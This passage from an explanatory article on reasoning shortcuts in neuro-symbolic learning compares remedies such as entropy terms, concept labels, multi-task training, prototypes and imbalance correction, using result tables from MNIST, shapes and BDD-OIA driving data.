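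In *A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning*, He and Li (2025) prove that a task of this kind is learnable if and only if the corresponding system of constraints has exactly one solution. If the system has several, the expected concept error with unlimited data depends on how much the solutions disagree. A user can therefore check the rules for ambiguity before training.

The table shows label and concept F1 scores in percent, averaged over ten runs. The entropy term rewards a network for using all ten digits about equally often. The concept labels cover only the digits 4 and 9.

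| Training | DeepProbLog: labels / concepts | Semantic loss: labels / concepts | Logic tensor networks: labels / concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and rules only | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| With reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| With entropy term | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| With concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| With entropy term and concept labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
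| With all three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Without further help, the networks misread nearly every digit, yet two of the three methods scored 98% or more on test sums that used the same combinations as the training data.

A network that swaps even and odd digits reads every digit below 5 as five too high and every other digit as five too low. The errors cancel only if a pair contains one digit below 5 and one that is 5 or above. This is true of all the training pairs but only 50 of the 100 possible ordered pairs, so accuracy would fall from 100% on the training pairs to 50% on all possible pairs if each were equally common.

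The third test used BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images labelled with which of four actions are permitted and with 21 yes/no concepts such as "road clear". DeepProbLog computed the actions using a program of traffic rules.

| Training | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels and rules | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With entropy term and concept labels | 68.3 | 61.7 |
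| Concepts learned from concept labels alone | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The concepts are hard to recognise: the network in the last row, which learned them directly, scored 60.3% on them. The network without concept labels scored 21 points lower, and for some actions it output the same combination of concepts whatever the image showed. Someone who chose a model by its action score would pick the second row and reject the models that recognised the concepts best. That matters if the rules change later or if people rely on the concepts to understand a decision.

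### Labels for some of the concepts

On the driving data, concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points but lowered the action score by about three. They did not help with left turns, because many images in which a left turn was permitted had the necessary concepts marked as absent.

On MNIST-EvenOdd, concept labels alone barely helped, even though labelling the 4 and the 9 should be enough, since each determines every other digit in its row. Two labels are enough only if the network fits everything perfectly, and training is not guaranteed to reach such a solution. Logic tensor networks kept a label score of 98.1% while still misreading even the digits that had labels. With semantic loss, the concept score was 21.5%, about what a network would get by reading only the 4 and the 9 correctly. The semantic loss version uses a separate neural layer to predict the sum, so the sum can be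 right even when the predicted digits are wrong.

The combined remedies may succeed because the entropy term favours mappings that use all ten digits. Only two of the 36 do, the correct one and the full swap between even and odd, and a labelled 4 or 9 then excludes the swap.

Reconstruction also favours these two mappings. It trains a second network to rebuild the image from the reported concepts and a description of the handwriting, which is hard when two digits have the same reported value. It needs no extra labels, but the full swap also allows perfect reconstruction, and adding reconstruction alone did not improve the concepts with any of the three methods. Marconato and colleagues warn that reconstruction is also hard to achieve for complex images.

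### Training on a second task

A second task can remove the ambiguity without concept labels, although it needs its own labels and rule. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A network can get the sums 1, 2 and 4 right with one wrong reading of the digits, in which it reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. The products 0, 0 and 3 rule out that reading but, on their own, leave the 2 undetermined, because 0 times anything is 0. Together, the sums and products allow only the correct digits.

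| Task | DeepProbLog: labels / concepts | Semantic loss: labels / concepts | Logic tensor networks: labels / concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Multiplication | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Both | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

This was the most successful of their tests on incomplete data, but the second task has to distinguish the concepts that the first treats the same way. If those are pedestrians and red lights, a useful second task might be to predict whether the car should sound its horn.

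### Separate objects and uncertain ensembles

Processing each object separately needs no extra labels, and it removed every shortcut in the first experiment. But it requires inputs that divide naturally into separate objects, such as a pair of digit images, so it doesn't suit X-rays, where the signs can't be separated this way.

An ensemble tries to reveal the ambiguity instead of removing it. A user trains several networks and averages their concept probabilities. In the two-bit task, if half of the networks learn the correct reading and half learn the swap, the average probability that any bit is 1 is 50%, even though every network predicts the labels confidently. The user then knows not to trust the bits, and labelling a single image would show which networks are right.

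This method requires no extra labels until the user decides to resolve the uncertainty, but it requires training several networks that learn different solutions. If they all learn the same swap, the ensemble will be wrong with high confidence. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues lists such methods under "awareness", separately from those that try to prevent shortcuts.

### Prototypical networks

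Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons: Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts via Prototypical Neurosymbolic AI*, use a few labelled examples as fixed points of reference. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The average embedding of the labelled examples of a concept is that concept's prototype. For a new image, the probability of concept c is

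e^(−d²(c)) / (sum of e^(−d²) over all the alternatives)

where d(c) is the distance between the image's embedding and the prototype of c. If the squared distances to the prototypes of 4, 9 and 7 are 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 3%.

The rules then compute the label from these probabilities, and the label loss trains the network as usual. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that each update depends on both the rule violation and the image's closeness to the prototypes. They say that standard networks lack this property, but an ordinary softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities, gives a formula of the same form, with learned weights in place of the prototypes. The advantage more likely comes from recalculating the prototypes from labelled images throughout training. The network cannot start classifying 4s as 9s without also moving the labelled 4s away from their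 prototype.

They compared this design with networks that had no concept labels and with networks that first trained on the labelled examples. For the digits and shapes, the second group also trained on more than 150 altered copies of those examples. The table shows concept F1 in percent.

| Data and method | No concept labels | Trained on the examples first | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, DeepProbLog | 4 | 55 | 96 |
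| Digits, semantic loss | 4 | 42 | 98 |
| Digits, logic tensor networks | 5 | 39 | 95 |
| Shapes and colours, DeepProbLog | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| Shapes and colours, semantic loss | 20 | 90 | 92 |
| Shapes and colours, logic tensor networks | 22 | 90 | 90 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog | 8 | 5 | 16 |

The digit results are impressive because they needed only one labelled image per digit. Labelling every 4 and 9 would take about 3,360 labels if the 16 ordered pairs are equally common among the 6,720 training examples. Andolfi and Giunchiglia confirm that this remedy helps little on its own. For shapes and colours, most of the gain came from the labelled examples, and prototypes added at most three points.

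Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 images from the driving data with all 21 concepts, or 2,646 yes/no answers. The concept score doubled but remained very low, and the eight-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation across runs. There is firmer evidence that the network merged different concepts less, as a measure of such merging fell from 82% to 35%. The scores are not comparable with those of Marconato and colleagues, where DeepProbLog reached 39.4% without concept labels.

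Prototypes also depend on examples of nearly every concept. A concept without examples gets a random prototype near the average of the known ones. With DeepProbLog on shapes and colours, the score fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no examples, and to 42% when two had none.

### Rules that make some concepts harder to learn

Even if the rules allow only one perfect solution, a network can learn some concepts much better than others. Suppose it learns to recognize digits from pairs of images labeled only with their sum. A sum of 0 fixes both digits, while a sum of 9 leaves ten possible pairs. Averaged over all possible second digits, the sum allows 5.5 pairs when one image shows a 0 or a 9, and 7.5 when it shows a 4 or a 5. The labels therefore provide less information about the middle digits, even if all ten digits are equally common.

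Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2024) analyse this effect in *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning*, which appeared in 2025 as *Imbalances in Neurosymbolic Learning*. The imbalance is extreme in their main example, a task whose label is the larger of two digits. Suppose all digits are equally common and a network reads every 0 as a 1 but every other digit correctly. The label is wrong only when both digits are 0, so label accuracy is 99% while recall for 0 is zero. If the network instead reads every 9 as an 8, 19% of the labels are wrong.

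Wang and colleagues calculate the highest error rate each digit can have for a given error rate on the labels. When the digits are equally common, this limit is highest for 0 and lowest for 9, and 0 was also the hardest digit for the network they trained. If the labels are equally common instead, about 32% of the images show a 0 and only 5% show a 9. The order of the limits then changes, and 0 has the lowest. Ordinary class resampling can't balance the digits because they have no labels.

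Their correction starts by estimating how common each digit is from the labels alone. If 1% of the labels are 0, for example, and the two digits are independent, the share of 0s must be √0.01, or 10%. A program finds the shares of all ten digits that best explain the observed labels. Wang and colleagues then use these shares in two ways:

- During training, a method called LP assigns provisional digits to a whole batch of images. The digits must agree with the rule and the labels, match the estimated shares approximately, and otherwise stay close to the network's own predictions. The network then trains on them.
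- After training, a method called CAROT adjusts the network's probabilities for a batch of test images so that its predictions come closer to the estimated shares.

The table shows concept accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. In the photograph task, the label for a pair of images is their closest shared category, such as "animal" for a cat and a frog. The last row uses a version in which some kinds of object are much rarer than others.

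| Task | Semantic loss | With CAROT | With LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of three digits | 84.2 | 84.6 | 96.1 |
| Largest of four digits | 73.8 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Largest of five digits | 59.9 | 60.3 | 59.9 |
| Photographs | 69.8 | 69.8 | 80.2 |
| Photographs, unequal classes | 74.7 | 74.2 | 83.4 |

LP gave its most reliable gains on the photographs, where results varied by less than one point between runs. With three digits, the standard deviation without LP was 12 points, as large as the gain. With five digits, LP made no difference, perhaps because the labels provide too little information. For example, more than 40,000 combinations have 9 as their largest digit.

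CAROT barely improved these networks, though it improved some that were trained with other methods. It is also sensitive to errors in the estimated shares, and in one test a small error reduced accuracy by more than ten points. Neither method needs concept labels, but both assume that the rule is correct. Matching the overall shares also cannot correct a network that swaps two equally common concepts.
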